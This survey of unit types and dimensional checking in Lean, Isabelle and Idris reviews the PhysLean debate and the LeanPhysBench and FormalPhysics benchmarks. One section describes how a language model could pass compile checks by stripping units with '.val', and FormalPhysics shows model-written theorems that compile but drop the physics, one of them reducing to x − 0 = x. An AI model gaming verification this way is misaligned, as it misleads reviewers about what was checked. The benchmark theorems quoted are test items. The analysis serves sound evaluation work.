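In September, Bobbin and colleagues released a version that moved the dimension back into the type, with a cast inspired by those of Moreira-Rosa and Tao. Newton's law becomes `F = ↑(m * a)`. Tao's library doesn't need the arrow, but this version does, because its exponents can come from any number field and Lean has no concrete arithmetic to run. An automatic method proved the dimensions equal in every case that Bobbin and colleagues tried.

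Their main example is the Lennard-Jones potential, the energy of two molecules at a distance r:

V = 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶)

The types ensure that σ and r are lengths and that ε and V are energies. They don't catch a wrong exponent in place of the 12 or the 6, because σ/r is a pure number and so is any power of it. Bobbin's group had hoped to attach dimensions to an existing Lean definition of this function, written for real numbers, but this proved too hard, so they wrote a new definition with typed variables.

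### Isabelle's second equality and Idris's stored units

Types in Isabelle can't contain values such as a list of exponents, so Foster and Wolff write dimensions as type expressions. Isabelle doesn't evaluate these expressions, so L·T⁻¹·T and L are different types even though both mean length. Foster and Wolff therefore define a second equality, ≅, which can compare quantities of any two dimension types and is true if both the numbers and the dimensions agree.

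Because ≅ can compare quantities of different types, it shifts some errors from the type checker to the prover. `E = m • c` is a type error, but `E ≅ m • c` passes the type check and is merely false. Users will often need ≅, because even in correct laws the types on the two sides tend to be written differently. The alternative is a coercion, `dnorm`, which rewrites a quantity's type in a standard order. An extension to Isabelle works out the target type from the source, so the two should always match. If they don't, `dnorm` returns a quantity of magnitude zero. This keeps the logic sound, but a fault in the extension could leave a theorem that compiles and is about zero instead of the intended quantity.

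Botta and Jansson, in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, a 2026 journal article, built a small language for physics inside Idris, a programming language whose types can contain values. They hoped to interest climate modellers, whom they had failed to convert to functional programming in ten years of trying. Dimensions have integer exponents, and a function's type states the dimensions of its inputs and output:

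```
energy : Q Mass -> Q Velocity -> Q Energy
energy m v = m * (v * v)
```

If the second line is `m * v`, Idris rejects the definition. Each quantity also records its system of units, so `Val SI 3` and `Val CGS 300` are the same length. Addition first converts both quantities to SI. The system of units doesn't appear in the type, because Botta and Jansson think it shouldn't matter whether a length is entered as one metre or as 1.093613 yards.

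Because the exponents are integers, the language has no square root for quantities with dimensions. Idris therefore rejects the correct formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(l/g). Botta and Jansson work with the square of the period instead.

### The argument of September 2025

Joseph Tooby-Smith maintains PhysLean, a community library of physics for Lean that later merged with a quantum-information library to form Physlib. PhysLean had a separate definition of what makes an equation dimensionally valid, and users had to prove that their equations satisfied it. On 2 September Moreira-Rosa asked why this was necessary, given that the type checker in lean-units already rejected bad equations. The discussion came to involve four statements, given here in lean-units, where `c` is the speed of light:

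```
variable (E : SI Dimension.Energy) (m : SI Dimension.Mass)

example : E = ↑(m * c²) := sorry             -- accepted
example : E = ↑(m * c) := sorry              -- rejected
example : E.val = m.val * c.val^2 := sorry   -- accepted
example : E.val = m.val * c.val := sorry     -- accepted
```

The last line is Tooby-Smith's counterexample. `E.val`, `m.val` and `c.val` are bare numbers, so Lean is again comparing real numbers.

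Moreira-Rosa replied that the point of a unit system is to compute with quantities, and that an author who does so gets the check with no extra work, whereas proofs of invariance are cumbersome. Tooby-Smith agreed that they were cumbersome at the time, and blamed conveniences missing from the library. But Tooby-Smith argued that a statement in lean-units is valid only if it type-checks and its author used only operations that keep track of dimensions. Lean checks only the first condition, so a person has to check the second. When asked why anyone would write an equation with raw values, Tooby-Smith answered that one could as well ask why anyone would write a dimensionally wrong one.

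Moreira-Rosa is right about an author who cooperates. Such an author does no extra work and sees each error as soon as they type it. But a reader who receives the finished file can't tell from the fact that it compiles whether the author used quantities throughout.

Searching the file for `.val` only partly solves the problem, because the third statement also uses raw values and is correct physics. Tooby-Smith wanted a property that holds for both versions of E = mc² and fails for the raw version of E = mc.

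A week later Moreira-Rosa proposed a compromise, a function 𝒟 that returns the dimension of an expression. With it, one can prove that E and mc² have the same dimension and disprove this for E and mc, each in a couple of lines. Tooby-Smith responded with a function that multiplies a time by a length and calls the result a mass:

```
def wrongMul (t : SI Dimension.Time) (l : SI Dimension.Length) :
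    SI Dimension.Mass := ⟨t.val * l.val⟩
```

Here `.val` removes the labels and the angle brackets attach a new one. 𝒟 uses only the final label, so it returns a mass. Moreira-Rosa conceded that 𝒟 can't detect this and that PhysLean's definition should stay as well. Banning the brackets entirely isn't practical, because libraries need them to define their units. In Bobbin and colleagues' code, for instance, the metre is the length `⟨1⟩`.

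### Testing an equation by changing the units

Tooby-Smith's definition, posted in August 2025, is that an expression is dimensionally correct if its validity doesn't depend on the choice of units. A quantity has a given dimension if its number changes in the corresponding way when the units change. Suppose that the new unit of length is smaller than the old one by a factor λ, the new unit of time by a factor τ, and the new unit of mass by a factor μ. A length then gets a number λ times as large, and the other quantities follow from their exponents:

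- m becomes μm
- c becomes (λ/τ)c
- E becomes μ(λ/τ)²E

In the new units, the right side of E = mc² becomes μm × (λ/τ)²c², which is μ(λ/τ)² times its old value. The left side changes by the same factor. The factor is positive and cancels, so the equation holds in the new units exactly when it held in the old ones.

Changing units multiplies the left side of E = mc by μ(λ/τ)² and the right side by μ(λ/τ). Cancelling the common factor gives (λ/τ)E = mc. If the original equation held and E is not zero, the new one holds only if λ = τ, which leaves the numerical value of every speed unchanged.

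Suppose m is 2 kg, c is 3 × 10⁸ m/s and E has the raw value 6 × 10⁸, so that E = mc holds in SI. If we measure lengths in kilometres instead, c becomes 3 × 10⁵ and mc becomes 600,000, but E falls by a factor of a million, to 600, so the equation no longer holds. The same change takes both sides of E = mc² from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 1.8 × 10¹¹.

An equation that holds in one system of units may be false in another. Particle physicists often choose units in which c is 1, and in those units E = m, E = mc and E = mc² are all true of a particle at rest. A formalizer who copies E = m from a paper that uses these units into a library where `val` means the SI number writes a false statement.

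The test has to apply to particular values of E and m. If E = mc² is read as a claim about every energy and every mass, it is false in all systems of units, because an arbitrary E need not equal an arbitrary m times c². Read the same way, E = mc is also false in every system, so its truth value never changes and it would pass the test too.

PhysLean built this idea into its quantities. In Tooby-Smith's first version, a quantity is a function that gives its value in every system of units, together with a proof that these values scale correctly:

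```
def Dimensionful (M : Type) (dim : Dimension) : Type :=
  {q : UnitChoice → M // HasDimensions dim q}
```

M can be a type of vectors as well as numbers. Tao's library defines the product of two quantities to have the sum of their exponents, and Lean accepts this definition without proof, whereas in PhysLean it is a theorem. The difference is larger for calculus. lean-units computes a derivative on raw values and attaches the label the derivative should have. Tooby-Smith saw no way for such a library to do more than define the label, whereas PhysLean contains proofs that derivatives and integrals scale as physicists expect.

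The day after the argument, Tooby-Smith renamed the property `IsDimensionallyCorrect` and added examples on typed quantities with one-line proofs. This combines the two positions fairly well. Proving invariance takes almost no work for statements about typed quantities but requires a longer proof for statements about raw values.

### Which changes of units to try

Botta and Jansson formalize the same requirement for functions and call it the covariance principle. A function f satisfies it if there is one numerical function such that, in every system of units, measuring the inputs and then applying the numerical function gives the same result as applying f and then measuring the output. They prove that multiplication of quantities satisfies it.

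The strength of the requirement depends on which systems of units "every" covers. The simplest version of their language has two, SI and CGS (centimetre, gram, second). Converting from SI to CGS multiplies the numerical values of lengths by 100 and masses by 1000, but leaves times unchanged because both systems use the second. Speeds and accelerations are therefore both multiplied by 100, so a function that turned an acceleration into a speed by reusing its SI value would meet the requirement. E = mc would fail, because the conversion multiplies energies by 10⁷ and mc by 10⁵. Botta and Jansson say two systems are too few to express the principle, and they describe a version in which users can choose any reference length, time and mass.

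PhysLean can efficiently show that an equation is wrong by rescaling each base unit by a different prime. With 2 for length, 3 for time and 5 for mass, an energy is multiplied by 2² × 3⁻² × 5 = 20/9 and mc by 2 × 3⁻¹ × 5 = 10/3. Because prime factorizations are unique, two different dimensions never get the same factor. Moreira-Rosa completed a Lean proof of this for rational exponents in October 2025. The proof required a fact about logarithms of primes that Mathlib lacked.

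One such rescaling is enough to compare dimensions, but not to prove that an arbitrary function is invariant. The function x·sin(2π log₂ x) doubles when x doubles, so it behaves like a length if 2 is the only factor tried, but it does not generally triple when x triples.

Temperature is awkward because Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros as well as degrees of different sizes. The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same two temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, with a ratio of 1.36. PhysLean allows only changes of scale, so it treats temperatures as measured from absolute zero. Tyler Josephson, a co-author of Bobbin, mentioned an engineering formula that doesn't fit this approach, Antoine's equation for vapour pressure. Its three fitted constants depend on the units chosen for temperature and pressure. The formula works if its units are stated, but it fails the invariance test if someone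 enters the constants as plain numbers.

### Wrong labels that agree with each other

Proofs of invariance close the raw-value loophole, but they assume that the declared dimension of each variable and constant is correct. Some declarations in the libraries are wrong. *Dimensional analysis* (Moreira-Rosa, 2025), which announces lean-units, defines the katal, a unit of enzyme activity, as a mole times a second instead of a mole per second. Lean accepted the definition because any product of units is a unit.

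Bobbin and colleagues define the constants that fix the SI units, but two of the definitions are wrong. The luminous efficacy of green light has seconds cubed in the denominator instead of the numerator. Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, lacks the kilogram, although the paper's own table of definitions includes it. In both cases the declared dimension and the value contain the same mistake, so they agree and the code compiles. A user who wrote that an energy equals Boltzmann's constant times a temperature would get a type error, because the energy's dimension would include mass and the product's would not.

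Foster and Wolff avoid the first of these mistakes by writing the efficacy as 683 lumens per watt and defining the watt separately. They also test their definitions against each other. *A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements* (Foster and Wolff, 2026), the current documentation of their library, derives the metre from the speed of light and the kilogram from Planck's constant, and Isabelle checks both equations. A similar test that a katal times a second is a mole would have exposed the wrong katal. The document's introduction gives time the exponent −3 in the dimensions of force instead of the correct −2, in an explanatory passage that no proof depends on.

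### When a language model writes the statement

Suppose that a language model writes `E = ↑(m * c)` and gets Lean's error message back with a request for a repair. Several changes will make the statement compile:

- restore the missing square
- declare E as a momentum
- multiply the right side by a new variable k and declare k as a speed
- put `.val` after each quantity

Only the first is a faithful repair. The last is tempting because the error message is about types, and `.val` makes the types agree for any mismatch without requiring any physics. A model trained or prompted to produce code that compiles has an incentive to use `.val` that a physicist working for their own benefit doesn't have. Moreira-Rosa's advice to keep to quantities assumes that the author wants the check to catch unit errors.

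There are also legitimate reasons for a model to use raw values. Most of Mathlib's theorems are about real numbers, and one of Moreira-Rosa's own proofs about derivatives switches to `.val` halfway through. This is harmless inside a proof, since Lean still checks that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Raw values can cause errors in the theorem's statement and in the definitions it relies on, though some are safe even there. For example, Bobbin and colleagues' theorem that the Lennard-Jones energy vanishes at r = σ assumes `σ.value ≠ 0`, which is safe because a nonzero length is nonzero in any unit.

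A specification might state the traffic rule "speed at most 30" as `v.val ≤ 30`. This compiles in Tao's library, where it means 30 m/s even if the author meant km/h. It also fails the invariance test, because a vehicle at 20 m/s satisfies it in metres per second but not in centimetres per second. If the model has to keep v as a quantity, it must write something like `v ≤ 30 • kilometer / hour`, which names a unit that a reviewer can compare with the road sign.

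Some of the semantic checks used for mathematics would probably miss E = mc when its variables are plain numbers without units. If the equation is a hypothesis, a search for contradictions finds none, because many numbers satisfy it. A theorem that depends on this hypothesis can have a valid proof and still not describe energy correctly.

A stricter workflow would scan statements and definitions for raw values and hand-attached labels, and require a proof of dimensional correctness wherever they appear. The model could write these proofs, so the tedium that Moreira-Rosa objected to would matter less. E = mc on raw values would fail, and so would `wrongMul`. Declaring E as a momentum or inventing the speed k would still pass, so a person has to read the declarations.

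How often language models bypass dimension checks by using raw values is unknown. The libraries' developers haven't measured it, and compile rates don't show it because the raw version of E = mc counts as a success. Physlib now has a section, PhyslibAlpha, for large contributions, including ones written by AI. Beyond basic automatic checks, these get a single light review, in which a reviewer checks that the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable and is in the right place. The published criteria don't mention dimensions, and a reviewer who looks through a long file once could easily miss a `.val`.

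## LeanPhysBench: physics problems stated with unit types

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Lean4PHYS, a framework that consists of a benchmark for language models and a library, both based on Tao's unit types. In the benchmark, LeanPhysBench, models have to prove 200 physics theorems that experts wrote in Lean by hand. The library, PhysLib, is separate from the community library Physlib. It builds on Tao's code, covers the seven SI base units, and adds derivatives, physical constants and theorems for six fields of physics, of which mechanics is the most complete.

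Of the theorems, 104 come from university textbook material and the other 96 from practice problems for physics olympiads. Li and colleagues class 62 of the olympiad problems as easy and 34 as hard. Every theorem has passed Lean's type check with units attached, so any remaining mistakes are ones that unit types did not catch.

### One theorem line by line

Li and colleagues print this competition problem as an example. It is shown here without three of its hypotheses:

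```
theorem competition_mechanics_Ch2_Q32
    (m : Mass) (R : Length) (θ : ℝ) (v : Speed) (μ : ℝ) (N f : Force)
    (h_pos : 0 < m.val ∧ 0 < μ ∧ 0 < g.val)
    (r_def : r = sin θ • R)
    (h_horiz : sin θ • N - cos θ • f = m * v**2 / r)
    (h_vert : cos θ • N + sin θ • f = m * g)
    (fric_bound : ‖f.val‖ ≤ μ * ‖N.val‖) :
    ∀ ε : ℤ, (ε = 1 ∨ ε = -1) → f = ε • μ • N →
      v**2 = (sin θ - ε * μ * cos θ) • g * (sin θ • R)
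               / (cos θ + ε * μ * sin θ)
```

The equations fit a small body moving in a horizontal circle on the inside of a rotating bowl of radius R. N is the normal force from the bowl's surface, and f is friction. The conclusion gives the slowest speed at which the body doesn't slide down (ε = 1) and the fastest speed at which it doesn't slide up (ε = −1).

The second line contains most of the unit information. An expert decided that m is a mass, R a length, v a speed, and N and f forces. The angle θ and the friction coefficient μ are plain numbers. Nobody declared r, so Lean's default settings make it a new variable, and Lean infers from `r_def` that it is a length.

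`h_horiz` is the horizontal force balance. With exponents in the order length, mass, time, the right side is (0, 1, 0) + (2, 0, −2) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, −2), which is a force, as is the left side. If the velocity were not squared, the right side would be (0, 1, −1) and Lean would reject the line. It would also reject `h_vert` if mass, m, were used instead of weight, m * g. But it would accept either line with the sine and cosine swapped or a sign reversed, and it would accept `h_horiz` with the bowl's radius R instead of the circle's radius r.

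`h_pos` and `fric_bound` use raw values, so Lean does not check the units in these lines. Both are correct physics, because neither depends on the choice of units. But if the expert had typed `v.val` instead of `N.val` in the friction bound, the theorem would still compile.

Another problem in the benchmark defines a crate's friction coefficient as `Scalar.val f_s_max / Scalar.val n`, where the forces are 230 N and 500 N, and the answer is 0.46. If someone had entered the crate's mass, about 51 kg, as `n`, the same line would compile and give 4.5. Writing the relation as an equation between quantities, `f_s_max = μ_s • n`, would make this mistake a type error.

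The bowl theorem also lacks a hypothesis that R is not zero, a fault unrelated to units. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so if R is zero then m * v**2 / r is zero at any speed. If, in addition, θ = 45°, μ = 1, and N and f both equal mg/√2, then all the hypotheses hold, including the three omitted above. The theorem's conclusion for ε = 1 is then v² = 0, even though v could be 1 m/s. The printed theorem is therefore false, and no model can prove it until someone adds the condition that R is positive.

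### From a textbook question to a theorem

A textbook question usually asks for a value, but a Lean theorem must state a claim. The annotators therefore change "find the answer" to "prove that the answer is" followed by the answer. A language model writes a step-by-step solution, and the annotators extract the physical laws, initial conditions and target from it. The target may be a number, a formula or a statement about a physical state. One expert writes the theorem in Lean and adds any missing law to the library. Once the theorem compiles, at least two experts check that it is complete. According to the anonymous conference submission of *Lean4Physics*, models also checked the written solutions, and people reviewed the models' output.

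The experts were still needed after compilation because, as with ProofNet, a statement can compile without matching the original problem. Proving the statement doesn't show that it matches the problem either, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

The two versions of the paper print nine of the 200 theorems. Several of these besides the bowl problem have faults that both the type check and the expert reviewers missed.

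One theorem concerns a gas that starts at 15 °C and 101,000 Pa and ends at −44.5 °C and 868 Pa. These are standard values for the atmosphere at sea level and at 32 km, so the gas is probably in a weather balloon. Converting Celsius to kelvin only requires adding 273.15, but the theorem first multiplies by 1.8, as in a conversion to Fahrenheit. It therefore sets the temperatures to 300.15 K and 193.05 K instead of 288.15 K and 228.65 K, and the balloon's radius grows by a factor of 4.21 instead of 4.52. Lean accepts the numbers because the expert labelled them as kelvin. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B both proved this theorem, and the benchmark counts both proofs as successes.

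Another theorem gives the electric force between point charges as 9 × 10⁻²²/32 newtons instead of 9 × 10⁻⁴/32, which is too small by a factor of 10¹⁸. Li and colleagues print a verified proof of it, so the library's Coulomb constant is presumably wrong by the same factor. Writing 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 9 × 10⁹ would have this effect. The constant has the right dimension, so the type check doesn't catch the error here or in any other theorem that uses it.

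One capacitor problem weakens the unit check by assuming what it should prove. Casting charge divided by voltage to capacitance requires a proof that the dimensions match, but the theorem takes the match as a hypothesis. If the library defined the dimension of capacitance wrongly, that hypothesis would be false, and the theorem would be vacuously true without Lean reporting an error.

Two more theorems assume what they are supposed to prove. In a problem about two connected masses, half of the conclusion is identical to a hypothesis, and the other half is just a rearranged hypothesis. The second theorem, from the hard tier, is about a rope wound around a post. The physics consists of deriving a logarithmic law from a differential equation, but the theorem takes that law as a hypothesis, and the printed proof never uses the differential equation.

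Nine theorems are a small sample, and Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate other points, so the error rate in the whole benchmark could be quite different. The examples do show that a theorem with correct unit types can still have a wrong constant, a wrong conversion or a missing condition, even after expert review.

### Results with and without the library's text

Li and colleagues gave each model the problem in English and the theorem in Lean, and allowed 16 proof attempts. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one attempt (pass@16). In one condition, the prompt also contained the text of PhysLib from Lean4PHYS. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

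| Model | All 200, with library | All 200, without | Hard tier, with library | Hard tier, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 14.5 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 13.0 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 12.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
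| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues almost certainly swapped the two overall figures for Qwen3-8B, which they give as 2% with the library and 6.5% without. The model's results by tier correspond to 13 solved problems with the library and 4 without, and their reported average gain of 11.75 percentage points is correct only if the figures are swapped back.

Gains varied widely around that average. Gemini and Claude gained about 32 points each, while the three specialised provers gained 3 or 3.5. Without the library's text, the provers did better than all the general models. The provers had trained heavily on Lean mathematics, but apparently made little use of a long description of an unfamiliar library.

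The best result in the hard tier is 3 problems out of 34, and each problem is worth 2.9 points, so the differences between models mean little. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to long derivations and calculus. Some failures may instead be due to the theorems themselves, if other theorems lack a necessary condition, as the one in the bowl problem does.

The figures also vary between versions, but these differences don't affect the overall pattern. The abstract's figures of 16% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 35% for Claude match the table in the anonymous submission, not the one in the paper itself. The submission also reports 40.5% for Gemini and hard-tier scores of up to 11.8%. The published version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average gain of 11.90%.

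### Later provers

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work on the benchmark has concentrated on small open provers. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested newer ways of using three provers from the same families. In their method, the model proposes a proof plan in English one step at a time, scores each step, and writes proofs that follow the plan. Lean checks these proofs, and the results determine which plans the search extends. With 16 attempts and the library's text, the method raised the average score over five runs from 14.5% to 16.5% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, from 15.0% to 16.5% for Goedel, and from 13.5% to 15.0% for Kimina. Vamshi and Yang also checked whether any accepted proofs depended on the axiom behind `sorry`, and found some on a mathematics benchmark but none on LeanPhysBench.

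Training on formal physics has also produced a modest gain. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on about 5,500 lemmas, roughly half from PhysLean and half synthetic. Its score on 250 other PhysLean lemmas rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, or six more lemmas. The paper gives no score on LeanPhysBench.

Neither paper tested a 2026 frontier model on the benchmark. Such a model would probably score far above the 2025 figure of 39.5%, since many of the theorems need only substitution and arithmetic.

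### What the comparison leaves untested

The gain from 7.5% to 39.5% came from adding the library's text to the prompt, including its definitions, theorems and examples of use. This was the only difference between the two conditions. The theorems had unit types in both, so the gain isn't evidence that unit types help models to reason about physics. The experiment shows that a capable model proves more about an unfamiliar library when it can read the library, but it can't separate the effect of the unit definitions from that of the rest of the text.

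Measuring the effect of unit types on proving would require rewriting the 200 theorems with every quantity as a real number and comparing the scores. Models would probably do better on the rewritten theorems, because Mathlib's automatic methods work on real numbers directly. Several of Gemini's printed proofs begin by converting an equation between quantities into one between raw values. The extra difficulty may be worthwhile if unit types prevent bad statements, but LeanPhysBench cannot test whether they do, because models receive finished theorems that have already passed the check.

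The annotation process could have provided some evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report how many drafts Lean rejected for unit mismatches or how many compiled drafts the experts sent back. Readers can't infer the first number from the surviving theorems, because an author corrects a unit error as soon as Lean reports it.

A direct experiment would have a model translate the 200 English problems into Lean twice, once with unit types and once with real numbers. Experts who don't know which drafts Lean accepted would then judge whether each one is faithful. For each style, this would give the share of faithful drafts that Lean accepts and the share of unfaithful drafts that it accepts. Unit types make Lean a better filter if they raise the ratio of the first share to the second.

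Both rates could fall. Some of the printed theorems divide an expression by 1 for no physical reason, as in `v_0 + a * t/1`, probably so that Lean treats two types as matching. Lean may reject a correct law if the model that wrote it left out this division. The experimenters should also count how many drafts use `.val`, particularly if the model is given Lean's error messages and can try again.

Planting errors in the existing theorems would be easier but less informative, because the dimensions already determine that Lean will reject a missing square and accept a reversed sign. Nobody knows how often models make each kind of mistake when they write physics themselves. The closest published figure comes from the training data for PhysProver, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 29,330 new conjectures in the style of PhysLean and Lean accepted 23.8% of them as well-formed. That figure doesn't separate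 unit errors from invented names, undefined variables and other errors, and the conjectures have no source text to check them against.

The experiment should include a comparison with other automatic checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built tools that look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and divisions whose denominator might be zero. They ran the tools on about 10,000 problems from five mathematics benchmarks and their variants, and obtained 398 machine-checked proofs of defects. LeanPhysBench was not among the five. The division check is designed to catch gaps like the missing condition on R. None of the tools would flag the balloon's temperatures, because the theorem is consistent and true of a gas at 300.15 K.

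## FormalPhysics: Lean proofs that compile but lose the physics

Experts wrote the theorems in LeanPhysBench by hand and gave most of the variables unit types. More can go wrong when language models write both the theorem and the proof, using Mathlib's plain numbers instead of unit types. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) had models do this for 200 university physics problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. All 200 Lean files compile and contain complete proofs, but many prove something far simpler than the problem asks for, and one proves only that x − 0 = x.

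FormalScience is the name of the procedure, which dates from April 2026, and FormalPhysics is the dataset that came out of it.

### A compiler and a physicist in the loop

FormalPhysics started with 200 derivations from an earlier dataset, each a bare chain of equations. GPT-5.1 expanded them, five at a time, into questions with worked answers, and a physicist asked for changes where an answer didn't fit its question.

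GPT-5.1 then wrote the Lean code for about a third of the problems in a chat window, and Claude wrote the rest in a coding tool. The models were told to use Mathlib theorems and model the physics explicitly, without `sorry` or new axioms. Lean's error messages were fed back to the model until no errors remained. In the chat window, five problems took one to two hours.

The physicist then used a fixed prompt to ask the model whether the code still matched the physics, and judged whether its reply was acceptable. If it wasn't, the model carried out its own suggestions and the compile loop started again, for at most three rounds. This arrangement lets a physicist who knows little Lean do the job, which was one of its aims. But the physicist relies on the model's description of the code. If the model fails to detect that an integral has disappeared, its reply won't mention it.

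One physicist finished the dataset within a month, at a cost of about $50.

Meadows and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each English question with its Lean statement. The model rated 72% of the statements as preserving the question's logic and 72.5% as representing its mathematical objects accurately. Both scores were the lowest of the seven datasets compared. ProofNet scored 77.5% on both. Meadows and colleagues attribute the low scores to vector calculus and to Dirac notation, the standard way of writing quantum states, neither of which Lean supports directly.

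### Compile rates and matching scores

Meadows and colleagues also tested how well models translate the 200 questions without a physicist. The table gives percentages of those questions. "Agent" means the model had tools and up to 25 rounds of compiling and repair. The last column comes from a second judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which didn't score the agents or the finished dataset.

| Model | Method | Compiles | Logic preserved, GPT-4.1-mini | Logic preserved, Qwen judge |
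|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-7B | one attempt | 51.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | one attempt | 14.5 | 76.5 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | one attempt | 13.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | one attempt | 4.5 | 73.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | one attempt | 1.0 | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Sonnet-14B | agent | 52.0 | 10.5 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | agent | 31.0 | 72.5 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | agent | 5.5 | 59.0 | – |
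| GPT-5.1 and Claude | FormalScience | 100.0 | 72.0 | – |

Statements from Kimina, a specialised translator, compiled three and a half times as often as GPT-5.1's but preserved the logic about a seventh as often. Choosing a translator by compile rate would favour Kimina, even though at most 21 of its 103 compiling statements can be faithful by the first judge's standard, because that judge accepted only 21 of its 200 statements. The judge scored statements whether or not they compiled, and most of the GPT-5.1 statements it accepted don't compile.

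Across methods, the compile rate barely predicts matching. Meadows and colleagues report a correlation of zero, to one decimal place, between the compile rate and the average of three judged scores. They call this a trade-off, but a trade-off would produce a clearly negative correlation. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is zero only if the finished dataset counts as a method, alongside three agents, five single attempts and five attempts revised after error messages. Without the dataset, it is about −0.3, which is still compatible with no relation with only thirteen methods.

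This correlation doesn't show whether Lean is a useful filter for physics. As with ProofNet, that depends on how much more often a model's faithful statements compile than its unfaithful ones. The published scores don't include this ratio, which could be high for every model in the table even though models with high compile rates don't match better.

Some evidence suggests that requiring statements to compile makes them less faithful. When GPT-5.1 revised its statements after seeing the error messages, 82% preserved the logic and 17% compiled. The finished dataset, which was made with a physicist's help and compiles in full, scored ten points lower on preserving the logic. This loss isn't inevitable. Among the agents, GPT-OSS-20B's compile rate rose from 4.5% to 31% with almost no change in its matching score. Qwen3-Sonnet-14B reached 52%, but its statements rarely had anything to do with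 the question.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. With the Qwen judge, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.5% to 28% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 73% to 12.5%, slightly below Kimina's. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first on every measure, and the other judge also accepted nearly all of the GPT-5.1 output that the Qwen judge accepted. The Qwen judge therefore seems to be mainly stricter, though it is also a weak model and one of the five under test. The 72% for FormalPhysics comes from the more lenient judge alone, and a stricter one might have given a much lower figure.

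These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones translate better. But Lean code that compiles still may not state the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and the post suggests that some formalizations were unfinished. But a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked Lean code could easily assume that the main theorem has been checked.

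### What Lean verified instead

Meadows and colleagues use "drift" for differences between the physics and the Lean code. They sort drift into four kinds and ask what Lean verified in each.

The most serious is notational collapse, in which a simpler object replaces a physical one. A quantum state |Ψ⟩ is a vector in a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions. One problem involves such a state and its value Ψ(x) at a position x, and the written solution integrates over a delta function. The Lean version declares Ψ to be a single complex number. Lean therefore verified only that z·z* = |z|², where z* is the complex conjugate of z, which is true of every complex number and involves no quantum mechanics.

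Another collapse is harder to notice. The number operator, which counts the quanta in an oscillator, is N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip), where q and p are the operators for position and momentum. Multiplying out gives

N = ½(p² − ipq + iqp + q²)

The Lean theorem declares q and p as complex numbers, although it has exactly this right-hand side, with pq and qp as separate terms, and so looks like a statement about operators. For the operators, qp − pq = i, so the two middle terms add up to −1 and N = ½(p² + q²) − ½. With complex numbers, the middle terms cancel because qp equals pq, and the −½ is missing. That half is the oscillator's zero-point energy, which it has even in its lowest state.

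In abstraction elevation, the calculation disappears into the assumptions. One problem asks for the potential energy of a charge q at distance r, by integrating the electric force along a path from infinity, where the potential φ is zero. The Lean theorem is

`q * (phi r - 0) = q * phi r`

and the proof cites the library's fact that x − 0 = x. There is no force, path or integral. A proof of Gauss's law for gravity does the same on a larger scale. The law relates the flux of the gravitational field through a closed surface to the mass inside. The derivation integrates Poisson's equation over the volume and applies the divergence theorem, which turns a volume integral into a surface integral. In Lean, slightly shortened:

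```
theorem gauss_from_poisson (G S V₁ V₂ : ℝ)
    (hPoisson : V₁ = (4 * π * G) * V₂) (hDivThm : S = V₁) :
    S = (4 * π * G) * V₂
```

S, V₁ and V₂ are arbitrary real numbers, although their names suggest a surface integral and two volume integrals. Lean verified that if S equals V₁ and V₁ equals 4πG·V₂, then S equals 4πG·V₂.

In proof strategy substitution, Lean verifies the intended statement, but by a different argument from the written one. In one problem, the goal is ∂²v/∂x² = −∂²u/∂x∂y. The written solution differentiates directly, while the Lean proof uses the fact that equal functions have equal derivatives. This hardly matters for a specification, since people rely on the theorem and not on how it was proved. It would matter to a teacher or to someone checking the written derivation, because a gap in the original argument could go unnoticed.

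In implicit premise selection, the Lean version states assumptions that the physicist left out. For example, in a problem that differentiates √(1 + x²), the Lean version adds the premises that the expression under the root is positive and the denominator is not zero. Lean verified under these premises that the derivative is x/√(1 + x²). Meadows and colleagues consider this the only clearly beneficial kind of drift, and they rate the examples where no other kind occurs above the original text. But the Gauss theorem also consists of added hypotheses. A reader has to decide whether each new premise is a background condition or the result that was supposed to be proved, because Lean does not distinguish between them.

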